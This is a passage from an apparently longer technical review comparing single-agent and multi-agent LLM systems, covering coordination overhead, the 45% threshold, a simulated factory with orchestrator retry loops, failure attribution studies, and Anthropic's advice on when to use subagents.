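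Kim and colleagues also give each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1 and suggest that teams stop helping above about 0.40. This rule doesn't work well, since Finance Agent (0.407) had the largest gain from teams and PlanCraft (0.419) had the largest loss. The score is also partly circular, because one of its three components is how much performance teams lost on the benchmark. Whether the parts of a task can be done separately matters more than how complex the task is.

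*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) takes a more precise criterion from distributed systems theory. A task needs coordination for correctness if and only if new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Reading another company filing usually just adds a fact, so agents can collect filings without consulting each other. But using six blocks of diorite removes them from the inventory and can ruin another agent's plan. In DART's meeting example, learning that a participant was busy on Tuesday overturned both the list of possible times and the invitations. Designers can use the criterion to identify where agents have to coordinate, but not to determine whether a team would beat a single agent.

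Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, adds a limit on what agents can gain by talking to each other. Let Y be the correct answer, X_shared the evidence that every agent has, and X₁ to X_K the evidence that only one agent each has. If

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0

then the private evidence contains no further information about the answer, and neither can any conversation between the agents. The proof is short: agents compose their messages from the evidence they have, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than that evidence does. The agents may still reach a better answer by processing the same evidence more thoroughly, but a single agent could use the extra computation too.

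The PlanCraft agents all see the same inventory, so they have little new information to share, whereas the finance agents search different sources and can share what they find. But a single agent with enough turns could search all those sources itself, so the finance result depends on whether the single agent had a fair budget.

### The overhead of coordination

Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the extra turns a team takes, relative to a single agent. The orchestrated team averaged 27.7 turns per task and the single agent 7.2, so the overhead is

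(27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 285%

| Architecture | Turns per task | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Debate | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Orchestrated | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

On average, the orchestrated team took almost four times as many turns as the single agent and solved about the same share of tasks.

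These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that all architectures had equal computing budgets. Kim and colleagues report matching the architectures on maximum iterations and on reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per task. But the settings they list allow the single agent 10 iterations, while three workers with three iterations each over five rounds could use 45. The paper also reports 3.1 times as many successes per token for the single agent as for the orchestrated team. Since the two had almost the same success rate, the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps only the reasoning tokens were matched, which would still leave total computing unequal.

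*PACE* sensibly proposes that, in such unequal comparisons, a team's advantage should count only if the single agent used at least as many resources, and a team's loss only if the single agent used no more. By this rule, the loss on PlanCraft is good evidence against the team, which did worse with more computation. The gain on Finance Agent is inconclusive, because a single agent with three or four times the budget might have matched it.

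Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies, including this one, to see how often that happens. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single model that answered once, but in 53 of them the lead disappeared when the single model answered several times and software took the majority answer. On average, teams with an orchestrator or assigned roles scored 5.8 percentage points below such stronger baselines. One hand-designed team, however, won all three of its comparisons by an average of 17 points, though all three used the same benchmark. The audit includes only the software and command-line results from Kim and colleagues, so it omits Finance Agent, where teams did best.

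Better communication could reduce some of the overhead. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the losses in growing teams to agents reading without limit. Its system, ScaleMAS, assigns no jobs and lets agents publish findings in a shared store. Its performance kept improving up to 128 agents. At an agent dropout rate of 20%, a rival system that sends every result through one coordinator lost more than half its score. Reid and colleagues warned about this single point of failure.

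Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of n agents takes 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 turns, or 157 turns for ten agents. The formula comes from the averages of a few small teams, so the figure for ten agents is a rough guess. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that such exponents can change between sessions even with the same model. On a coding task where agents could organise themselves, the scaling exponent was 1.76 in one session and 2.44 in another. A single run of a team is therefore weak evidence, particularly on loosely structured work.

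### Two measures of error

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and an orchestrated team amplifies them 4.4 times. The single agent fails on 53% of tasks, so the first figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often, which would be a failure rate of over 900%.

The large numbers describe *trace-level* amplification, an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in records of the runs. *Task-level* amplification is the ratio of failed tasks:

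A = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

| Architecture | Trace-level | Task-level, from average success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Debate | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Orchestrated | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level figure at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above the values in the table, which come from the average success rates in their paper. Either way, independent agents fail somewhat more often than a single agent, and orchestrated teams fail about as often as a single agent does.

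The trace-level measure is also hard to interpret because it is meant to capture coordination failures but is highest for agents that don't coordinate. Kim and colleagues explain that these agents repeat each other's errors and nobody corrects them.

The comparison suggests that an orchestrator can be a useful checker. In the orchestrated team, agents left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for the single agent, and contradicted themselves in 9.1%, compared with 12% to 19%. Misunderstandings between agents, which a single agent can't have, occurred in only 1.8% of the orchestrated team's cases, but in 12.4% for the hybrid team, where workers also message each other. The orchestrator's checks could explain the improvement, but the study didn't test a single agent with a separate checker, so it can't show that dividing the work among agents was necessary.

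### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb that adding agents helps when a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks and hurts when it solves more. This is plausible because, if a single agent already succeeds 80% of the time, a team can fix few failures and could fail at many tasks the agent would have solved alone.

The threshold comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. Let x be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect of adding agents is then proportional to

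0.040 − 0.236x

This is zero at x = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%.

That point's location is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could easily be zero or negative. The second number is statistically significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.004), but not in one that accounts for the results coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105).

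Kim and colleagues still call this loss of benefit their most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's success rate holds up in the stricter analysis. That term is positive, and by itself it shows only that architectures in general do better on tasks that a single agent finds easy. The threshold also depends on a different term, which does not hold up in that analysis.

They also checked the rule on 16 pairs of model and benchmark, eight each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It was right in 15. But this check uses the best of the four teams in each case, and each score comes from only 20 tasks. If all five architectures were equally good, one of the four teams would come out on top about 80% of the time by luck. A company that has already decided on an orchestrator needs to know how that team does:

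| Single agent's success | Pairs | Orchestrated team better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 45% or more | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The rule is therefore more useful as a warning against teams than as a reason to build one, and even the warning is somewhat exaggerated. With 20 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 45% can easily score 55% by luck, since that takes only two extra solved tasks. An equally good team that scores 45% then appears to be 10 points worse. Yang and Shi (2026) prove in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that this kind of luck produces a downward trend even where none exists.

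Results from three newer models fit the 45% rule. On BrowseComp-Plus, an orchestrated team raised GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Stronger models have since replaced all those in the study. The new models will score above 45% on more of the old benchmarks when working alone, but companies will also give them harder jobs, on which they may score well below that. The published abstract calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

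### How well the equation predicts

The full equation has 20 parameters, including terms for overhead, error amplification and the number of tools. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results left out of the fit. A four-parameter version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The coordination measures therefore add almost nothing to the prediction. One reason may be that each measure has a single value per architecture, so the 260 results contain only five different values of overhead. The equation can't easily separate the effect of overhead from other differences between the architectures.

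The equation does better at ranking architectures. It picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a version based only on the model's ability and 20% for random choice. But these configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. For the three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best, with 56% success. The hybrid team scored between 39% and 44% and was never the best. The 87% result is a reason to trust the equation on familiar tasks, but a company with a new kind of workflow would have to run its own comparison.

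Kim and colleagues also conclude that coordination is especially harmful on tasks with many tools, but the evidence for this is weak. WorkBench has by far the most tools, 16, and the orchestrated team lost only 1.2% there, while the debating team gained. The orchestrated team lost much more on PlanCraft, with four tools, and on Terminal-Bench, with two. Kim and colleagues even recommend a debating team for tasks with many tools. They base their claim about harm on a negative coefficient for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools, which is no longer significant in the stricter analysis (p = 0.205). The coefficient's sign also seems to contradict the claim, because a single agent is the most efficient architecture and a negative coefficient should lower its predicted performance relative to teams as tools are added.

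An additional experiment on BrowseComp-Plus bears on which agent should get the expensive model. Orchestrated teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did slightly better than the reverse:

| Model family | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% |
| Google | 18% | 23% |

This suggests spending more on the workers, but the differences are small. With OpenAI and Google models, both mixtures did much worse than a team of only strong models. With Anthropic models, the paper gives two figures for the all-strong team, 32% in one place and 43% in another, so it's unclear whether mixing helped.

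### A test with customers

None of the six benchmarks includes a user who takes part in the work. Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Perera and colleagues used for RAC. An LLM plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The team has an orchestrator that talks to the customer, a database agent that is the only one with tools, and a policy adviser. This team is closer to a workflow of specialists than the teams in Kim and colleagues' study.

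Yang and Shi preregistered their plan and ran about 7,950 conversations. They capped each team's output tokens at roughly four times what a single agent typically wrote in a conversation. In 13 combinations of model and industry, the team passed checks that its basic mechanisms worked. Of these, it did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. The team lost in all ten combinations where the single agent scored clearly above 45%, as the rule predicts. But it also lost in the two where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a team should help.

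To find out why, they ran the three weakest combinations again without the cap. They also tested a single agent that followed the team's procedure of planning and reviewing each action, in one context and under the same cap:

| Model and industry | Single agent | Team with cap | Team without cap | Single agent, team's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, telecoms | 32.7% | 19.3% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
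| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecoms | 34.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 44.0% | 45.3% |

In both telecoms cases, the single agent with the team's procedure beat the team on the same budget. This is one of the few experiments that keep the procedure fixed and vary the number of agents, and it suggests that dividing the work among agents itself made the team perform worse. Coordination used up the budget, and conversations that hit the cap account for 74% of the team's loss across the 13 combinations. Without the cap, the team using Gemini matched the ordinary single agent but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens.

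The team had a serious flaw, however, because its orchestrator never saw the definitions of the tools that the database agent used and so sometimes ordered actions that didn't exist. The database agent carried out only 25% of the orders to change data exactly as written, well short of the 90% that the plan required. Showing the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment. The single agent that followed the team's procedure could see the definitions, which may explain part of its lead. The results are evidence against this particular team more than against orchestrated teams in general, and they show the risk of hiding too much from an orchestrator.

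Using a different LLM to simulate the customer also changed the result in the airline case, from a tie to a 10-point gain for the team.

The policy adviser didn't measurably prevent harmful actions. Single agents made database changes that the task didn't call for in 55 of 1,950 conversations, and teams did so in 43, a difference that could be due to chance. Conversations that failed because the system never made a necessary change rose from 126 with single agents to 268 with teams. The adviser could give an opinion only when the orchestrator consulted it, which in several combinations happened in fewer than 25 of 150 conversations. It also couldn't stop a change, unlike the coded gates described earlier.

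## One agent or seven in a simulated factory

In Kim and colleagues' orchestrated teams, all the workers had the same tools. In a factory, the work divides naturally by machine. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, October 2026) compares two ways to run a simulated factory, one with a separate step agent for each machine and the other with a monolithic agent that runs every machine.

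The simulation copies a small demonstration line that puts up to five wooden blocks on a plate. A hexagonal conveyor belt connects six modules: a plate dispenser, two assembly modules, a quality inspection module, a recycling module that takes the blocks off rejected plates, and a delivery station. After recycling, a rejected plate goes back to assembly.

| Design | Agents | Who moves the belt | What the prompts contain |
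|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrated | An orchestrator and six specialists | The orchestrator | Orchestrator: which module handles which block, and where a plate goes after inspection. Specialist: its own module |
| Peers | Six specialists | Each agent, at its own edge of the hexagon | The agent's own module, its part of the orders, and which peers it may message |
| Monolithic | One | That agent | The whole factory, every tool, the full procedure and all orders |

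Every agent used Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card. Each design attempted nine production tasks ten times, for a total of 270 runs across all designs.

### The state tracker and the filter

Before each model call, software adds a snapshot of the factory to the agent's prompt. The snapshot lists where the plates are, which parts of the belt are occupied, which blocks remain and what the inspections found. A state tracker builds it from events that the simulation publishes whenever something changes. The agents therefore don't have to reconstruct the state from their own history, and the software can delete old history to save tokens.

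A filter uses the same information to hide physically impossible actions from the agent. For example, the inspection tool isn't on the agent's list until a plate is inside the inspection module. Unlike the policy gates described earlier, the filter checks only whether an action is physically possible, so it still allows the agent to send a plate to an assembly module that has spoiled the last ten plates.

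To test the snapshot, Köhle and colleagues took it away from the monolithic agent. The solve rate fell from 93% to 88%, only four or five extra failures in 90 runs. They call the snapshot critical for diagnosing faults, but a difference this small could be due to chance. Still, the snapshot plausibly helps, because most of the extra failures came in tasks with hidden faults. Without a snapshot, an agent can't easily tell a broken machine from its own mistake about where a plate is.

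A real factory would need sensors to produce such a snapshot. If the tracker relied on the machines' own reports, a belt that falsely reported a move would make the snapshot wrong too.

### Results on nine tasks

| Task | Orchestrated | Peers | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5. Single orders, including one with an empty magazine and one with a defective block | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6. Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
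| 7. All blocks in the first assembly module are defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 8. The first assembly module reports inserting blocks but doesn't | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9. Part of the belt reports moving a plate but doesn't | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| **Average solve rate** | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| **Average time** | 279 s | 353 s | 163 s |
| **Average tokens** | 375,000 | 222,000 | 312,000 |

The orchestrated team succeeded in 78 of its 90 runs, and the other two designs succeeded in 84 each. That gap could be due to chance. The differences on tasks 7 and 9 are much larger and point in opposite directions.

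On the first six tasks, in which the machines have no hidden faults, the orchestrated team used the fewest tokens. It averaged 91,000 per run, compared with 156,000 for the peers and 161,000 for the monolithic agent. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that coordination added overhead. In the factory, 92% to 98% of tokens were input. The monolithic agent rereads every tool description and a long history at each call, while a specialist rereads only a short prompt about one machine.

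The orchestrated team also wasted fewer actions. It used the minimum number of tool calls in every run on four of the six tasks, while the monolithic agent did so on only one. The monolithic agent was faster, taking 100 seconds compared with 127, because it sends no messages.

The time and token averages should be read with some caution. The peers were slow partly because several agents competed for one graphics card. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the averages cover all ten runs or only the successful ones, which matters most for tasks with many failures.

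### The orchestrator's retry loop

In task 7, the only sign of trouble is that plates from the first assembly module keep failing inspection. The solution is to switch to the second module, which has good blocks of the same types.

The orchestrated team solved this task in two of ten runs. In the others, the orchestrator alternated between the assembly and inspection agents and never tried the second module. These runs timed out after about 17 minutes and two million tokens. At the cloud prices Köhle and colleagues quote, that many tokens cost about 26 cents, so the blocked machines would probably be the bigger expense in a real factory.

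Even the two successful runs took 258 and 292 tool calls, although 18 would be enough for an agent that knew about the defect. In task 5, each rejected plate adds 21 calls to the minimum. At that rate, the orchestrator had about a dozen plates rejected in each run before it changed modules.

The monolithic agent switched assembly modules in all ten runs, after considerably fewer calls. In one run, its reasoning included "maybe I should try the other assembly module". It had inserted the blocks itself, had received the inspection results in the same context, and had the second module's tools on its list. The orchestrated team split this evidence between agents. The assembly agent's context showed which blocks it had inserted, the inspection agent's context showed that the plate had failed, and the orchestrator received a reply from each.

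But the orchestrator also had the inspection results in its snapshot and had information that the second module existed, so missing information can't fully explain the loop. Each peer saw less of the factory than the orchestrator did, yet the peers solved nine of ten runs.

Two other differences may have contributed, although the study didn't test either. The orchestrator's prompt specified which module handles which blocks and where to send a plate after inspection, so it may have returned the plate to the same module because it was following those instructions. Köhle and colleagues also gave the monolithic agent a much longer history. An orchestrator with a short history can see that the current plate has failed but not that the previous eight did too.

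### The silent conveyor fault

In task 9, the part of the belt that leads clockwise to the first assembly module is broken. The tool for moving plates returns a success message, but the plate does not move. The solution is to send the plate counterclockwise around the hexagon.

On this task, the orchestrated team succeeded in all ten runs and the monolithic agent in four. The orchestrator operates the belt itself and has few other jobs. After it orders a move, the next snapshot shows that the plate hasn't moved. The monolithic agent gets the same contradictory evidence, but its context also covers assembly, inspection, recycling and delivery. Köhle and colleagues say this wider job caused it to get stuck in long retry loops. The monolithic agent averaged over a million tokens.

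The peer agents solved five of ten. Each controls the belt only at its own edge, so an agent that notices the fault has to get several others to carry the plate by a longer route.

The orchestrator therefore solved every run when the fault was in the machine it operated, but only 20% and 70% of runs on the two tasks where the fault was in a specialist's machine. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but an orchestrator plausibly diagnoses its own actions better because it sees their effects directly and learns about a specialist's actions mainly from a report.

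### Leaving out one task

Task 7 accounts for most of the orchestrated team's failures and more than half of its tokens. The table shows how the averages change without it, and how they change without task 9 instead:

| Tasks counted | Orchestrated | Peers | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 87%, 375,000 tokens | 93%, 222,000 | 93%, 312,000 |
| Without task 7 | 95%, 172,000 | 94%, 206,000 | 93%, 293,000 |
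| Without task 9 | 85%, 399,000 | 99%, 185,000 | 100%, 218,000 |

Without task 7, the orchestrated team has the highest solve rate and uses the fewest tokens. But this exclusion was chosen after the results were known, and an equally arbitrary exclusion gives the monolithic agent a perfect score. The calculation helps locate the orchestrated team's problem, but it isn't evidence that the team is better. Even the average over all nine tasks depends on how many faults of each type the researchers included.

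### Would a halt have broken the loop?

Köhle and colleagues didn't test a rule that halts an assembly module after three of its plates in a row fail inspection, so we have to infer the effect of such a rule from how their software works. The software already has most of what the rule needs, since the tracker records inspection results and the filter can remove a module's tools from every agent's list.

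In task 7, the rule would almost certainly have broken the loop, but it might not have completed the order. It would remove the first module's tools after three rejected plates, which would take about 63 calls, or roughly four minutes at the pace of the failed runs. If the orchestrator then switched to the second module, it would finish after about 80 calls. If its routing instructions prevented the switch, the run would still fail, but much sooner, and the halt could alert a person.

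A halt after a single failure would disrupt task 5, where one block is defective and the second attempt succeeds. A higher threshold would make needless halts rarer. If 5% of plates from a healthy module failed at random, two failures in a row would occur once in 400 pairs of plates, and three in a row once in 8,000 sets of three.

The rule can also halt the wrong machine. Some orders use both assembly modules, and a failed inspection doesn't show which one was at fault. If the inspection module broke, the rule would shut down two working assembly modules.

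Ordinary code should keep the count used to decide when to halt. The inspection agent sees every result, so it is a natural candidate for the local authority to halt, but it would have to keep count while software trims its history.

This rule doesn't depend on knowing the cause of the failure, although it is easy to think of in hindsight. It would apply equally to the false insertions in task 8. The belt would need its own rule, such as closing a segment after two reported moves have left the plate in place. That rule would probably have helped the monolithic agent most, so halts like these aren't a reason to prefer a team.

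The nearest experimental evidence comes from text games. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) studied an agent called Jev. On one game, Jev solved all 36 tasks in which it didn't repeat itself, but only three of the 64 in which it did. When Jev got into a loop, software let another model take over for up to two actions. Compared with takeovers at random moments, this raised the success rate by 25 and 11 percentage points on two games, with about the same number of actions by the second model. On a third game the differences were smaller. The timing of an intervention can therefore matter, though bringing in another model is different from halting a machine.

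Jev counts as repeating itself when it takes the same action at least three times in the same observed state. That test might miss the factory loop, because every attempt uses up blocks, which changes the state. Counting failed inspections avoids this problem.

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) describes *SupervisorAgent*, which watches other agents and gives them guidance, but reports that this guidance can fail to break a stubborn loop. The supervisor can intervene only twice per subtask, a limit meant to keep it from getting stuck as well. Removing a tool from the list, by contrast, doesn't depend on the agent following advice.

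Clearing an agent's memory between attempts could even make the factory loop worse. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) argues that failed attempts left in the context contaminate later ones, and derives that clearing the context reduces the number of attempts needed. That helps if the cause of the failure is in the context, but if the cause is a magazine full of bad blocks, clearing the context removes the evidence that the module is at fault. The failure count should therefore be stored outside the agent's context, for instance in the state tracker.

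### How common are loops?

The factory's time limit eventually ended each loop, but some agents have no such limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. One loop continues as long as the model requests another web search, and each time the program sends the growing list of results back to the model.

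Common agent frameworks offer limits on turns, retries and time, but developers sometimes leave them out or put them where they don't cover the repeated steps. The search found problems in under 1% of projects. That figure is weak evidence of how often agents get stuck, because the search looked for missing limits in the code and deliberately excluded loops like the factory's, where a limit exists but the agent makes no progress.

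*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how often agents repeat themselves. Six experts read 150 records of multi-agent runs and developed a list of 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misunderstandings between agents, and checking of the work. The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). An LLM then labelled 1,642 records, with a kappa of 0.77.

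Repeating steps was one of the main problems, at 15.7% of failures. Not recognising when to stop made up 12.4%, and incorrect checking 9.1%. The factory loop fits the first category and arguably the second, since the orchestrator had no point at which it gave up on a module. The inspections were right every time but the orchestrator didn't act on them, so the loop wasn't a failure of checking.

The shares come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation and may differ for current models. They also cover only multi-agent systems, so they can't show that teams repeat themselves more than single agents do. A single agent can get stuck in the same way, as the monolithic agent did with the belt.

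### How much is the orchestrator's fault?

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute most failures to the orchestrator. They built four systems, for research reports, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, each with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. They classified each failure by hand, as a planning or routing error by the orchestrator or as a tool error by another agent. The orchestrator was responsible for 67.7% of failures on average, and for 79% in document retrieval. It often lost track of the task's state, then repeated steps or stopped too early.

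The paper reports neither the number of failures nor how well the annotators agreed. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that the figure partly reflects the orchestrator's position. The orchestrator has to deal with other agents' mistakes, which makes its own failure rate look higher.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result in 220 failed runs of three systems. Orchestrators and planners accounted for 18% to 29% of failures, and agents that do concrete work, such as browsing the web or editing code, accounted for about half. Experts labelled these runs too, with substantial agreement.

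The rule for assigning blame doesn't obviously explain the gap. Chen, Wang and colleagues blame the step at which failure became inevitable. If an orchestrator misses another agent's error that it was supposed to catch, it gets the blame, which should raise its share. Both studies also included a version of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with an orchestrator and fixed specialists. But the tasks, models and other details differed, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for orchestrated systems in general.

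The same rule is hard to apply to the factory loop, because the orchestrator could have switched modules at any time until the run timed out. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) has a rule for loops. The planner is responsible if it keeps giving the same command despite repeated errors, but if it tries new approaches and the results are still wrong, the agent carrying them out is responsible. By this rule, the orchestrator is responsible for the loop in task 7.

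### Entropy as a warning sign

Zhu and colleagues also try to explain why orchestrators fail. They measure how uncertain an orchestrator is about which agent to call next, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that it calls agent i. Their test system has seven agents to choose from. If the orchestrator is certain, H is 0, and if all seven are equally likely, H is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. They model its course over a run as

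H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term describes swings in uncertainty that shrink as the orchestrator makes progress. The second describes uncertainty that grows as the context fills, and H₀ is a constant. The paper tests this on 679 generated tasks with a checkable answer at each intermediate step. In a 12-step test, higher entropy correlated with lower success at each step (−0.73).

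This is weaker support for the theory than it sounds. Entropy tends to rise and accuracy to fall over a run, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The equation has six constants and the main fits cover only six steps, so a close fit is unsurprising. The logarithmic term also grows without limit, although the entropy can't exceed 2.8 bits.

Entropy would probably be a poor way to detect the factory loop. An orchestrator that keeps alternating between assembly and inspection fails because it assigns too much probability to the next step in the loop, so its entropy should be low.

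Two of Zhu and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the equation. In one, they replaced the other agents' outputs with correct ones, and the size of the swings, A, fell from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the orchestrator's uncertainty therefore came from poor information from the other agents, which is another reason to doubt that it causes two thirds of failures.

In the other, they varied how much the orchestrator reasons before each decision. GPT-5 got 25.1% of steps right at a high reasoning setting and 30.2% at a low one, with about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the other agents' reports. GPT-5 is several generations old, so a company would have to repeat the comparison with its own model before choosing a setting.

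## Anthropic's research system and its later advice to merge subagents

The factory's agents all had to track the same belt and blocks. Many research questions, by contrast, split into independent parts, and Anthropic built an orchestrated team of agents to answer them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) explains how the Research feature of its Claude assistant works.

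The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* gives a typical task: find every board member of every information technology company in the S&P 500. There are 65 such companies, and a single agent would search for them one after another. Anthropic's team divides the work:

1. A lead agent, which is the orchestrator, analyses the question and plans the search.
2. It creates several subagents and gives each one part of the question.
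3. The subagents search in parallel, each in its own context, and return condensed findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings into an answer.

Another agent handles the citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. The search subagents all do the same kind of work. They have no information about each other and can't coordinate while they work, so the layout is hub-and-spoke.

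### How much of the gain comes from extra tokens

The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's internal evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. If this is a relative gain on a score capped at 100%, the single agent scored at most about 53% (100/1.902). It therefore had a lot of room for improvement, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less as single agents get better. The subagents used a smaller model than the single agent, so a stronger model can't explain the gain.

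Extra tokens might explain the team's 90.2% gain over a single agent. According to Constellation Research, the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent uses about four times as many. The team therefore used roughly 15/4, or 3.75, times as many tokens as a single agent. This is the ratio to compare with the 90.2% gain, although summaries often cite the 15 instead.

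Anthropic also analysed scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance. That figure can't be applied to the 90.2% gain, which came from a different test. The analysis also doesn't show what a single agent would have scored with a larger budget. Anthropic would have to give one Opus 4 agent nearly four times as many tokens to find out, and it has published no such test. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for unequal budgets, the gain is inconclusive.

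A single agent can't always make good use of a larger budget, though, because its context fills up. Suppose each of the 65 companies takes one search, which adds 5,000 tokens. A single agent accumulates 325,000 tokens, and if it rereads its whole context at each call, it rereads 10.4 million tokens in total. Thirteen subagents with five companies each would hold at most 25,000 tokens apiece and together reread only 650,000. But software could save nearly as many tokens with one agent by clearing its context after every five companies and keeping only the names. The team would still finish sooner because its searches run at the same time.

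### Cognition and OpenHands on shared context

Also in June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. It argues that single-threaded agents, which work in one continuous context, are more reliable. Sista AI contrasts this position with Anthropic's.

In Cognition's example, an orchestrator splits up the task of copying the game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two pieces that don't fit. Showing both subagents the full request would prevent some misunderstandings, but they could still choose clashing styles, because neither sees what the other is doing. Every action involves small, unstated decisions that later work has to be consistent with.

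Graham Neubig, a developer of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, had argued in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* (2024) that roles divided to suit one task may not suit the next, and that information gets lost when agents pass work on. He favours a single agent with a strong model and a few general tools, plus extra instructions when a task needs them.

These objections apply more to coding than to research. Two subagents can read about different companies without making incompatible decisions, but two programmers changing the same game can't work so independently. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, Anthropic's system is less effective for tightly interdependent tasks such as coding, so Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than Cognition's title suggests. Research tasks can also depend on each other. If one subagent discovers that two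 of the 65 companies have merged, another may keep searching for a board that no longer exists.

### When Anthropic still recommends a team

By January 2026, Anthropic was warning customers against unnecessary teams of agents. *Building multi-agent systems* reports that some customers spent months on elaborate teams, then found that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well. In Anthropic's tests, teams typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Anthropic attributes this to coordination overhead but doesn't publish the measurements behind the range.

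It recommends a team in three situations. In each of them a single agent may have a way out, and Anthropic has recommended all of these alternatives too, some in later guides:

| Situation | Anthropic's example | Alternative with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant material fills the context | Looking up an order adds over 2,000 tokens to a support conversation | A tool that returns only the useful fields |
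| Parts of the job can run in parallel | Research on markets in Asia and in Europe | Several tool calls at once |
| The agent confuses tools or has conflicting instructions | Over 40 tools for three business platforms | Tool search, which loads tool definitions on demand |

The alternative for parallel work, running several searches at once, is the weakest. It saves time, but all the results still end up in one context. Anthropic values parallel agents mainly for thoroughness rather than speed, because a team does so much more computing that it often takes longer overall than a single agent.

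For developers who do build a team of agents, Anthropic advises dividing the work by the context it needs rather than by its type. An agent that writes a feature should also test it, because its context already includes the reasons for the code. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

This is an argument against many teams of step agents, which divide a workflow by kind of step. In the invoice workflow, the matching agent and the rules agent need almost the same information, so by this criterion they should be one agent. Checking is an exception, because a verifier that runs a program's tests doesn't need to know how anyone wrote the program. Anthropic finds that separate verifiers work well in many fields, although they tend to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. It therefore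 recommends explicitly telling the verifier to run the complete set.

### How a skill replaces a specialist

A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. Until then, the agent sees only a short description of the skill. The five step agents in the invoice workflow could become one agent with five skills. To approve the invoice, that agent would load the spending rules into a context that already contains the whole invoice, including the note on page two about a new bank account.

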